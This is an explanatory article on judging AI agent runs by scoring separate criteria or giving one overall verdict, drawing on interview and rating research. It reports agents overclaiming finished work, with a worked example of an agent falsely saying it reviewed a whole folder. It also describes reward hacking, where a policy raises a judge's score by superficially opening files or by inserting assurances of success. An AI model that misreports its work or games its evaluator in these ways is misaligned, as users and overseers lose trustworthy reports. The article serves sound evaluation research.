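# Scoring AI agent runs in separate parts before an overall verdict: accuracy and gaming

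## Two ways to judge a long agent run

In decomposed evaluation, a judge scores separate parts of a piece of work before reaching an overall verdict. A holistic judge gives only the overall verdict. Job interviewers who rate set qualities one at a time before judging the candidate predict job performance better than those who simply talk and form a view. Developers of AI agents now face the same choice of method when they judge whether an agent did what its user asked. Does scoring the parts first make those judgments more accurate, and does a list of separate criteria give a capable agent new things to game?

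An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It receives a request, takes an action such as opening a file or clicking a button, sees the result, and picks the next action, until it stops and reports back. The trajectory is the full record of one run: the actions, what the agent saw, its stated reasoning and its final answer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (s0, a1, s1, a2, ..., aT, sT), where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. A judge (the paper calls it a "verifier") is a function that takes the user's goal and the trajectory and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure.

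People can judge long agent runs, but slowly. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled computer-use runs step by step, which took between 5 and 20 hours per task. So developers increasingly use AI models as judges instead. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI judge. A passive judge works only from the material it is given, usually the request and the trajectory. An agentic judge can also gather evidence itself by reopening a file, querying a database or running the code again.

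### Why long runs are hard to judge

The evidence that a long run failed may be in a single step. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on desktop recordings with a median length of 121 steps. Human annotators recorded pairs of closely related tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions within pairs to produce runs that look finished but answer the wrong request. One instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting the logo exactly as requested. In another recording, the work is complete but a message goes to the wrong Slack channel, and one of the strongest models tested accepted the run. Without the instruction, a different model called 98.9% of the recordings successful, matched and swapped alike. Failures of this kind are visible only when the run is compared with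 the request in detail.

A judge also can't save effort by looking mainly at the end of a run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected smartphone runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, there were 48 such runs. The most common cause, in 12 of them, was that the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed proof of success earlier in the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one. On failures where replaying the run can confirm the decisive step, the rule does little better than chance. It matches annotators' labels 67% to 96% of the time, but the paper attributes this to how annotators wrote the labels.

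Sometimes the record doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. A trajectory may show the agent saving a file without showing what the file now contains, and You et al. point out that a passive judge cannot check.

That leaves the agent's own account of what it did, which is a poor substitute. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or failed to support. In one session, an agent said its change would create some missing database tables. The agent had made the change, but the new routine discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

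Agents appear to do no better at office-style reviewing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models folders of files to review, all small enough for the model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though seeing one distinctive line counted as touching a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

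### One run, judged twice

Suppose an office manager gives an agent a folder of 24 supplier contracts. She asks for a draft email to the finance director and a spreadsheet listing the renewal date, notice period and yearly cost of every contract that renews before 31 March. The agent must not send anything.

The run takes 150 steps. At step 12 the agent lists the folder, but the listing stops after 22 names, and the agent overlooks a note that more files exist. It reads the 22 contracts carefully (steps 13 to 95), fills in a tidy spreadsheet with eight rows (steps 96 to 130), drafts the email, and reports that it has reviewed the whole folder. It never opened the other two contracts, one of which renews on 15 March. The manager asked for every such contract, so the run fails.

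A holistic judge receives the request and the trajectory and decides whether the agent succeeded. Nearly everything it reads is competent work, so it may or may not notice step 12. If it accepts the run, the verdict alone doesn't show where the judging went wrong.

A decomposed judge starts with five criteria drawn from the request and scores each from 0 to 10.

| Criterion | What the judge finds | Sub-score |
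|---|---|---|
| Coverage: did the agent open every contract? | 22 of 24 | 4 |
| Accuracy: do the rows match the contracts? | Yes, apart from one rounded cost | 9 |
| Format: are the columns and the draft email there? | Yes | 10 |
| Limits: did the agent send nothing? | Yes | 10 |
| Report: does the final summary match the record? | It claims the whole folder | 2 |

Scoring the parts separately helps here because the coverage question makes the judge count files, which exposes the failure. But this only works if someone thought to include coverage. If the list had included only accuracy, format and limits, the judge would have given three high scores and been confident in the wrong verdict.

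### What "decomposed" leaves open

Researchers use the word for procedures that differ in at least three ways, and a result about one procedure need not hold for another.

The table above splits the run by quality. A judge could instead split it by time and score the reading, the spreadsheet and the email separately. Time segments are shorter and easier to read, but some failures span them. For example, a judge needs the folder listing at step 12 to tell that the summary at step 150 is false. Later segments also depend on earlier ones. The tasks in OSWorld-Pro break into 9.2 subgoals on average, and an agent has to finish the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. Rosset and colleagues warn that where criteria overlap, one early error makes an agent lose points repeatedly on later criteria.

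Designs also differ in how independent the scores are. In the least independent design, the judge model gives all five scores in response to a single prompt. Its general impression can then carry over from one score to the next, which psychologists call the halo effect. For example, a polished spreadsheet might raise the score for coverage. Using a separate call for each criterion hides the other scores from the judge, but if every call includes the same 150 steps, the same polish can still influence every score. Stricter designs include in each call only the evidence relevant to its criterion.

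Real systems mix these approaches. Rosset and colleagues generate their criteria from the task alone, before the model sees the trajectory, because a model that writes and scores criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. They select the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately, but then rescore the whole list together, which makes the scores less independent. Other systems in You and colleagues' survey show each judge the other judges' reasons and let them argue.

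The last choice is the aggregation rule, which turns sub-scores into a verdict. It can affect the verdict more than the scores do. In the office example, the plain average is 7.0, so a judge using that average with a pass mark of 6 accepts a failed run. A rule that every criterion must reach 6 rejects it. A judge who reads the five scores and then decides would presumably check whether the two unopened contracts mattered, find that one did, and also reject the run. Rosset and colleagues use two rules. The first divides points earned by points available to measure how well the agent worked, and the second gives a separate yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

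### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

The fullest description of scoring the parts before reaching an overall verdict comes from work on business decisions. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management professors Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony presented such a method, the Mediating Assessments Protocol. They worried that people form an impression early, from little evidence, revise it slowly, and interpret later facts to fit it. Their running example is a board deciding whether to buy another company.

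1. Fix the assessments in advance. Before weighing anything, the deal team names a handful of attributes that matter, such as expected savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the target's managers.
2. Make each assessment independently. Each chapter of the team's report ends with a rating of how strongly the facts in that chapter argue for or against the deal. The rating ignores the other chapters, and it ignores how important the topic is.
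3. Review the assessments one by one. Board members consider each rating, first alone and then as a group, and accept or amend it. They hold back general remarks about the deal.
4. Judge the whole. Once every rating is on display, the board discusses the acquisition as such and votes.

As an exception, the board can stop early if it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud in chapter two. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because a formula leaves no room for interactions between criteria. They prefer that the board take make-or-break questions first. In a later version, *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein add that assessments should take an outside view where possible, comparing the case with similar ones instead of rating it in isolation.

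The protocol saves intuitive judgement for the end because its purpose, Kahneman said in an interview published by the NZ Herald, is "to delay intuition". The idea goes back to his work for the Israeli army in 1956, when he replaced interviewers' overall impressions of recruits with separate ratings of six traits. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the overall impressions had. An intuitive judgement made after the ratings was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

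Many AI rubrics (lists of criteria, often with weights) follow the first step and perhaps the second, but then add up the points, whereas the protocol ends in a judgement. Evidence for the protocol itself is also limited. Kahneman and Sibony conceded in the same interview that quantitative evidence is very hard to get, because big strategic decisions are rare and difficult to compare, and they relied on evidence from hiring. Only experiments on AI judges can show whether a model reading a trajectory forms the kind of early, lasting impression that the protocol is meant to prevent.

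### Counting a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge scores 100 trajectories for which people have already established the truth.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, which is 12 of 60, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects, which is 6 of 40, or 15%. The share of accepted runs that failed is different from both rates. It is 12 of 46, or 26%, and the remaining 74% is the judge's precision.

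Overall agreement is 82%, but some of that is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. Here the judge accepts 46% of runs and 40% actually succeed, so chance agreement is 0.46 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.60 = 0.508. Observed agreement is 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.508) / 0.492 = 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it more intuitive to think in terms of disagreements. This judge disagrees with the truth 0.37 times as often as it would by chance.

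The correction matters most when one outcome is rare. If 95 of 100 runs fail, a judge that rejects everything is right 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. In practice, the highest kappa a judge can reach is also well below 1, because people disagree about long runs too. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators judge the same web runs, and the annotators' kappa with one another on success or failure was only 0.53 to 0.57.

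A single score can hide opposite patterns of error. Lù and colleagues tested two models that judged runs from a fixed set of screenshots on the harder part of AgentHorizon. When they averaged each model's accuracy on successful runs with its accuracy on failed runs, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 69.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 68.6%. But the Qwen model misjudged 56% of the failed runs and only 5% of the successful ones, while GPT-5.5 misjudged 19% of the failed runs and 44% of the successful ones.

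### Measuring with a score and training on it

Which habit is worse depends on what the score is for. If the agent has never trained on the score, the purpose is to measure how good the agent is, or which of two agents is better, and both kinds of error distort the answer. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that accuracy balanced over successes and failures correlated closely with ranking agents correctly, while precision had no relation to it.

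Training uses the same score to update the model. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task many times. The judge scores the attempts, and an update makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely next time. A false negative wastes a good attempt, while a false positive teaches the policy to repeat a bad one. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a small phone agent with two judges of equal accuracy (88.8%) but different precision. At its best point, the agent trained with the more precise judge succeeded on 42.6% of easy tasks, against 39.9% for the other. This is weak evidence, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and the researchers themselves call the comparison suggestive.

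Researchers normally measure a judge's error rates on runs by agents that were not trained on that judge's scores, but in training the runs change in response to the scores. If the coverage criterion in the office example counts opened files, a policy can learn to open all 24 and read one line of each. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score while moving away from what the score's designers wanted to measure. A single overall verdict does not prevent this by itself, since a policy can also learn to write as if the task were finished. Yang and colleagues cite a simulator that raised its judge's scores by inserting assurances of success. A judge with a 20% false positive rate before training may have a much higher one after a few thousand updates. The training scores will look excellent throughout, so the increase will go unnoticed unless someone keeps checking runs by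 other means.

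## Structured assessment of people: what it improves and how candidates adapt

Researchers have compared separate ratings with overall impressions most thoroughly in hiring, where both can be checked against how well the people hired later do the job. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and then forms an opinion of the candidate. In a structured interview, the employer decides at least part of the procedure beforehand, such as the questions, the qualities to rate or the rating scale.

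### How well interviews predict performance

An interview's validity is the correlation between candidates' interview scores and their later job performance, which a supervisor usually rates. Validity would be 1 if scores tracked performance perfectly and 0 if the two were unrelated. The leading recent estimates are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones (*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

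Neither validity is high. Suppose an employer takes two candidates at random and hires the one with the higher interview score. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the employer gets the better performer about 64% of the time at a validity of 0.42 and about 56% of the time at 0.19, compared with 50% by chance.

Validity also varies widely between workplaces. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reports a standard deviation across settings of 0.19 for structured interviews and 0.16 for unstructured ones. The middle 80% of structured interviews have validities from 0.18 to 0.66. The bottom of that range is slightly below the average for unstructured interviews, so roughly one structured interview in ten predicts performance less well than the average unstructured one. Some of this variation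 probably comes from careless design, and some from differences between jobs and in how employers measure performance.

### The range-restriction dispute

Until 2022 the standard figures were higher. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones in a 1998 review that more than 6,500 later works cite. They took both numbers from a 1994 paper by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people, but Schmidt and Hunter used only the studies in which supervisors rated performance specifically for research. That left 36 correlations for structured interviews and nine for unstructured ones.

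The raw correlations in those studies were 0.28 and 0.21, and statistical corrections account for the rest of the reported values. The less controversial correction adjusts for noise in performance ratings. Two supervisors rating the same employee agree only moderately, with a correlation of around 0.6, and this noise lowers any correlation between interview scores and rated performance. Dividing by the square root of 0.6 compensates for it and raises the estimates to about 0.37 and 0.27.

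The other correction is for range restriction. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hires. If it interviews 100 people and takes the 50 highest scorers, the scores of those 50 differ much less than the scores of all 100, and the correlation with performance among them is weaker than it would have been had everyone got the job. The usual formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

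r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires. McDaniel and colleagues used U = 1.47. With that value, an r of 0.37 gives 0.51, and an r of 0.27 gives 0.38.

Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but object to the value of 1.47. Only 14 of the 245 studies supplied the data for it. Only studies of applicants can supply such data, but about 80% of the studies in meta-analyses of hiring methods test current employees. Employers hired these people by another method before researchers interviewed them, so selection narrowed the range of their interview scores only to the extent that the other method selected for the qualities the interviews measured.

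Hiring the top half of applicants on the interview score itself cuts the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its original value. Hiring on something that correlates at 0.5 or less with the interview leaves it at 0.90 or more, unless the employer takes no more than one applicant in ten. Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the range correction for the older studies, since nobody had recorded which of them used applicants. They then added a 2014 meta-analysis by Allen Huffcutt and colleagues, which shared only 10 of its 91 main studies with the older set. They corrected only its applicant studies for range restriction, and averaged the two sets to get 0.42 and 0.19.

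Most of the gap between structured and unstructured interviews in that average comes from the newer studies. The older set gave 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones, while the newer set gave 0.45 and 0.18.

Critics reply that studies of current employees can suffer from range restriction too. People drift towards jobs that suit their abilities, and employers have usually judged those abilities somehow, even without a formal test. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but say the effect is large only when the old hiring method correlates above 0.70 with the new one and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They doubt that the average study meets these conditions. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) add in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that correcting for range restriction in some hiring methods but not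 others biases any ranking of the methods. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) reply in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these complaints have nothing to do with their rule of not correcting without good data.

Much of this argument is about whether interviews beat intelligence tests. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, notes that the structured-interview estimate rests on 105 correlations from 7,864 people, while the estimate for intelligence tests rests on 884 correlations from 88,894 people. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, had already raised a more serious challenge to the claim that structure helps. When they reanalysed all the older studies of job performance with a different range correction, the advantage of structured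 interviews over unstructured ones disappeared.

Their correction assumes that employers selected people on something other than the interview score. Selection then acts on the candidates' real qualities, and leaves the random error in the score alone. So when a noisy score shrinks by a given amount, the qualities behind it must have shrunk by more. The formula is:

u_t² = (u_x² − (1 − ρ)) / ρ

Here u_x is the standard deviation of observed scores among hires divided by that among applicants, u_t is the same ratio for the underlying qualities, and ρ is the reliability of the interview, or how closely two interviewers agree. Oh and colleagues set u_x at 0.68, which is 1/1.47. This makes u_t 0.60 for structured interviews, which have a reliability of 0.84, and 0.49 for unstructured ones, which have a reliability of 0.71. Unstructured interviews therefore receive the larger correction, and both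 kinds end up with a validity of 0.56.

Oh and colleagues also checked for missing studies. If researchers publish every result, small studies should scatter evenly above and below the average. There seemed to be too few structured interview studies below the average, so a standard procedure added 19 hypothetical ones to restore the balance, which lowered the estimated validity of structured interviews to 0.45. The procedure added none for unstructured interviews. Oh and colleagues treat this adjustment as a sensitivity test, since nobody can check whether the 19 studies exist.

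| Studies and treatment | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Older studies with research ratings, raw | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| The same, corrected for noisy performance ratings | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| The same, also corrected for range restriction (the 1998 figures) | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| All older studies, range correction of Oh and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same, with 19 missing studies filled in | 0.45 | 0.56 |
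| Newer studies, raw | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Newer studies, Huffcutt's own corrections | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Newer studies, corrections of Sackett and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Older and newer studies averaged by Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The tie at 0.56 depends heavily on applying 0.68 to every study, including the many that tested current employees. If the true figure for those studies is nearer 0.90, as Sackett and colleagues argue, the formula gives 0.88 for structured interviews and 0.86 for unstructured ones. Both then receive nearly the same correction, and the structured advantage remains. In the newer studies, it also remains after Huffcutt's large corrections. So structured interviews probably predict job performance better on average, but the size of the advantage is quite uncertain. The raw gap was 0.07 in one set of studies and 0.23 in the other.

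### Which part of the structure helps

The term "structured interview" covers a range of practices. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) list 15 of them in *The Structured Employment Interview* and count how often each appeared in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010. The average interview used fewer than six.

| Practice | Share of interviews using it |
|---|---|
| Better types of question, such as asking about past behaviour | 78% |
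| The same questions for every candidate | 74% |
| Questions based on an analysis of the job | 71% |
| A separate rating for each answer, or several rating scales | 71% |
| Anchored scales, which describe what earns each score | 66% |
| Interviewer training | 52% |
| Several interviewers | 45% |
| Combining the ratings by formula | 11% |
| No discussion of candidates between interviews | 4% |

The interview evidence for decomposed evaluation is mainly about common questions and separate ratings on anchored scales. Few of the interviews combined the ratings by formula, and hardly any included steps to stop interviewers influencing one another, though some of the articles may not have described every practice used.

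Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the individual practices. Levashina and colleagues did not settle whether six practices are enough or what each additional one adds. Nine years later, Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews* (2023), still described the choice of practices as a largely unexplored source of variation in validity. There is some indirect evidence, though.

Averaging several unstructured interviews also improves prediction. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Schmidt and Ryan Zimmerman, who found that three or four unstructured interviews together predict about as well as a single structured one. That would make sense if much of the benefit of structure comes from reducing noise, since averaging several interviewers' views also reduces noise, without anyone rating qualities separately.

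*Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the new estimates, argues that a hiring method predicts well when it measures the qualities the job requires. Employers who plan their questions tend to ask about those qualities. On this view, a good part of the benefit comes from deciding what to look for, and an employer who chose the wrong qualities would gain little by rating them separately.

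A fixed list can also leave out something useful. McDaniel and colleagues found that structured interviews predicted performance in training with a validity of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for unstructured ones. To explain this, Oh and colleagues suggest that a free conversation may pick up general mental ability, a strong predictor of how fast people learn, even when it isn't on the list. In an earlier meta-analysis, interview ratings correlated with general mental ability at 0.52 when structure was low, but only at 0.35 when it was high.

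### Combining ratings by formula or by judgement

To turn test scores, interview ratings and references into a decision, an employer can use a formula that gives each item a fixed weight and adds them up, or ask an expert to read everything and make a judgement. The formula is usually more accurate, as Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues found in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013).

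Their meta-analysis compared combining information about candidates by formula with combining it by expert judgement, across work and academic outcomes including supervisors' ratings, promotion and university grades. Judgement was substantially less valid for multiple outcomes, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the formula reached a validity of 0.44 and the experts 0.28, a difference of more than 50% in the formula's favour. In a later review, Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) concluded more cautiously that formulas match or outperform judgement, and noted that practitioners seldom use them.

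In Kuncel and colleagues' comparison, the experts and the formulas both had the separate pieces of information. The result therefore applies only to the last step, combining those pieces into an overall judgment. It doesn't show that scoring parts beats forming a single impression from the start.

It does, however, count against the Mediating Assessments Protocol's practice of ending with a judgement. In Kahneman's army interviews, the ratings and a final intuition together predicted best. This suggests a compromise in which the intuition enters the formula as one more score, so it cannot override all the others.

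The choice of weights may also matter. Many employers use questionnaires about a candidate's background and experience. Sackett and colleagues estimate a validity of 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.09, when the scoring weights come from data on which answers predicted performance. When experts choose the scoring based on what they think should matter, validity is 0.22. These figures come from different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the data-driven questionnaire's validity is close to the structured interview's 0.42 and varies half as much from place to place.

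*Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, a 2013 paper by Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson, suggests that people combine information badly because vivid but weak information distracts them from dull but strong information. In an experiment, students predicted the grades that two fellow students would get that semester. They saw background information on both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of the two, asking whatever they liked.

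Predicted grades correlated with actual grades at 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Earlier grades alone would have predicted better than either, at 0.65. In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly answered questions by a rule that made the answers effectively random. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently and found meaning in those answers.

These were untrained students, and earlier grades predict later grades unusually well, so the interview could improve the predictions only a little and could easily make them worse. Employers rarely have a single number that predicts so well. But the experiment shows that extra information can make a judge less accurate without reducing the judge's confidence.

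### Halo effects in separate ratings

Separate ratings are useful only if raters judge each quality independently. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that they often don't, a problem he called a halo. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more strongly than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could. In one set, ratings of physique correlated at 0.31 with those for intelligence, 0.39 with those for leadership and 0.28 with those for character.

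Correlations alone can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really go together. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson avoided this problem in 1977 by holding the person constant. They showed 118 students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke with a foreign accent and acted warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students were largely unaware that their liking for him had affected their other ratings, so just asking raters to keep the scores separate may not achieve much.

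Structure reduces this problem without removing it. Kulikowski lists the halo effect among the biases that can enter interviews "structured or not". Some evidence on where it enters comes from assessment centres, where candidates work through several exercises, such as a group discussion and a role play, and observers rate the same qualities in each. In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher found that ratings of different qualities in one exercise agreed with each other more than ratings of the same quality in different exercises. Observers were apparently recording how well each exercise went overall. Researchers still disagree about how much of that is halo, because people do perform better in some situations than in others.

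Supervisors' ratings of job performance also contain halo, and almost all the results above depend on those ratings as the measure of performance. Ratings that a firm collects for pay and promotion show more leniency and halo than ratings collected for research, according to work that Oh and colleagues quote. In their reanalysis, the raw validity of structured interviews was 0.28 against research ratings and 0.23 against ratings made for the firm's own purposes. Candidates who charm interviewers may also charm their supervisors, so some of an interview's measured validity may reflect charm rather than job performance.

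### When experts' overall ratings beat a checklist

Medical schools have tested fine-grained criteria more directly. In a clinical examination, a student moves through a series of stations, one of which might be an interview with an actor playing a patient. An examiner may score a checklist of yes-or-no items (did the student ask about sleep?) or give global ratings, which are graded judgements of broader qualities such as how well the student organised the interview.

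In 1998, Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared checklists with global ratings in an examination of surgical skill. Experts' global ratings were more consistent from station to station than checklist scores and better distinguished trainees at different stages. Having the experts also fill in a checklist did not improve their global ratings.

A year later, Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family doctors each conduct two 15-minute interviews with simulated patients. The experienced doctors received the highest global ratings but scored lower on the checklists than both the residents and the students. A likely explanation is that experienced doctors recognise a pattern early and skip questions they no longer need, while students ask everything they have learned to ask. The checklists rewarded thoroughness, which is a reasonable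 sign of competence in beginners but a poor one in experts. However, the experienced doctors were not clearly better at the final diagnosis, so concluding that they did better depends partly on trusting the examiners' global ratings.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Jonathan Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of simulation-based assessment in 2015 and found that checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76. Examiners agreed about equally well on both, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings. Global ratings were still more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69. Both kinds of score usually related similarly to other measures of skill.

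In the studies where checklists did worse, a long list of small yes-or-no items was compared with a short list of graded qualities scored by experts. A global rating form for surgery typically has several scales of its own, such as care in handling tissue and economy of movement, so these studies don't show that one overall verdict is better than separate scores. The examiner's expertise also matters, because someone who doesn't know what good surgery looks like can record whether a student washed their hands but can't reliably grade those qualities.

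### How candidates adapt

Job candidates adjust what they say and do to get hired, which psychologists call impression management. They promote their achievements, agree with the interviewer and give compliments. *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, a 2009 paper by Murray Barrick and colleagues, pooled research on these tactics and on candidates' appearance and manner. All three were more strongly related to interview ratings than to later job performance, and they influenced ratings most in unstructured interviews, where interviewers have no set questions or scales to follow.

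Huffcutt and Murphy point to ample research showing that impression management is still common and effective in structured interviews. Work by Aleksander Ellis and colleagues in 2002 suggests that candidates fit their tactics to the format. Candidates mostly promoted themselves when asked about past experience, but turned more to flattery and agreement when asked what they would do in an imagined situation. Huffcutt and Murphy give the example of a brilliant but distant tax accountant who loses out to a livelier, less capable rival, even though the interviewer used carefully written rating scales.

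Employers can also tell candidates what they are looking for. In a 2008 study, Ute-Christine Klehe and colleagues tested this in simulated selection interviews. They told only some candidates in advance which qualities the interviewers would rate. Those candidates scored higher. Their ratings on different qualities were also easier to tell apart, presumably because they aimed each answer at the right quality. But the interviews did not become clearly better at predicting performance.

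Announcing the criteria may even make prediction worse, because working out what an assessor wants is itself a skill. Researchers measure it by asking candidates after each question or exercise what they think the assessor was rating, and comparing the answers with the actual criteria. In 2013, Anne Jansen and colleagues studied 124 people in a simulated selection procedure and had their real supervisors rate their job performance. People who were better at identifying the criteria did better both in the procedure and in their jobs. When the researchers controlled for this skill, the selection scores predicted job performance less well.

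That makes sense for human work, where bosses and clients often leave their expectations unstated and an employee who can infer them has an advantage. When the employer announces the criteria, the interview no longer measures who could have inferred them. In 2016, Pia Ingold and colleagues reported that an assessment centre that announced its criteria predicted job performance less well than one that kept them hidden.

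Preparing for known criteria can build the skill being tested, in which case it is not gaming. Sackett and colleagues observe that people can improve on work samples and tests of job knowledge through study and practice, and they count it as an advantage that an employer can tell rejected candidates what to work on. For example, someone who practises repairing radios for a radio-repair test becomes better at repairing radios. The problem arises when a candidate can raise the score with less effort than it takes to acquire the skill, for instance by rehearsing a story about a repair.

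An assessor can misjudge people's everyday behaviour even when they make an honest effort in the assessment. In American military research in the 1980s, soldiers carried out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Sackett and colleagues describe this as a measure of maximum performance, because most people try hard when watched for a short time. The same soldiers' performance over an ordinary month depended on effort as well as skill.

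### From candidates to trained agents

The validity figures for interviews don't transfer to AI judges. An interviewer uses an hour of conversation to predict months of work, and much of what determines the outcome hasn't happened yet. A judge of a trajectory assesses finished work, so a well-informed one should do far better than 0.42 suggests. An examiner watching a medical procedure is a closer parallel, and the benefit of separate criteria in that setting depended on how fine-grained the items were and how much the examiner knew.

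The findings about human raters apply fairly directly when people judge agent runs. A person who reads 150 steps of tidy work is prone to the same halo effect as an officer rating a tall soldier. An AI judge may or may not share these weaknesses. Its noise may also differ, because several copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's mistakes in a way that three or four separate interviewers would not.

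The evidence on candidates is most relevant to an agent that has not trained on the score, because it resembles a candidate who may have read the criteria but hasn't practised against the interviewer. If the agent's instructions include the rubric, its score may well rise, as the informed candidates' scores did, and comparing it with an agent that never saw the rubric would be unfair.

Training on the score removes several limits that human candidates face. A candidate sits a given interview once or twice and rarely learns which answer earned which rating, whereas a policy makes thousands of attempts and receives a score after each one. Candidates also have to work out what the interviewer wants, and the insight this takes is useful at work. Training can raise a policy's score without that insight, because each update strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the model represents the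 criterion. There is then no reason to expect a policy's skill at meeting the criteria to predict anything else. Deception also takes a candidate effort and risks embarrassment, but a policy is penalized only if the judge catches the deception and lowers the score.

None of these studies included the closest human equivalent, which would be a candidate who repeated the same interview thousands of times with the same interviewer and saw the marks after every attempt.

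## What statistics and incentive theory predict

Part of the benefit of structured interviews may come from having more scores to average. Elementary statistics gives the size of that benefit and shows when splitting a judgement makes it worse. What happens once an agent starts working towards the scores is a question about incentives, which economists studied long before AI agents existed.

### Averaging several noisy scores

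Suppose a judge gives a run k sub-scores, and each equals the right score plus a random error. The errors are zero on average. Each has variance s², which is its average squared size, and the errors in any two sub-scores have correlation r. If the errors are independent, their total has variance ks². Correlation adds another k(k − 1)rs², because errors in the same direction pile up. The average is the total divided by k, so its variance is the total's variance divided by k²:

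error variance of the average = s²(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The table sets s² to 1.

| Number of sub-scores | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Averaging six sub-scores with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.17 times that of a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.67, so the six sub-scores are worth about one and a half independent ones. Going from six criteria to twenty then lowers it only to 0.62, and no number of criteria can bring it below the correlation, 0.6.

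The halo effect raises r, the correlation between the scores' errors, and averaging can't remove an error that all the scores share. The scores themselves would correlate even if the judge were perfect, because agents that read carefully tend to do well on both coverage and accuracy. Measured agreement between AI sub-scores therefore reflects both shared errors and real correlation in quality.

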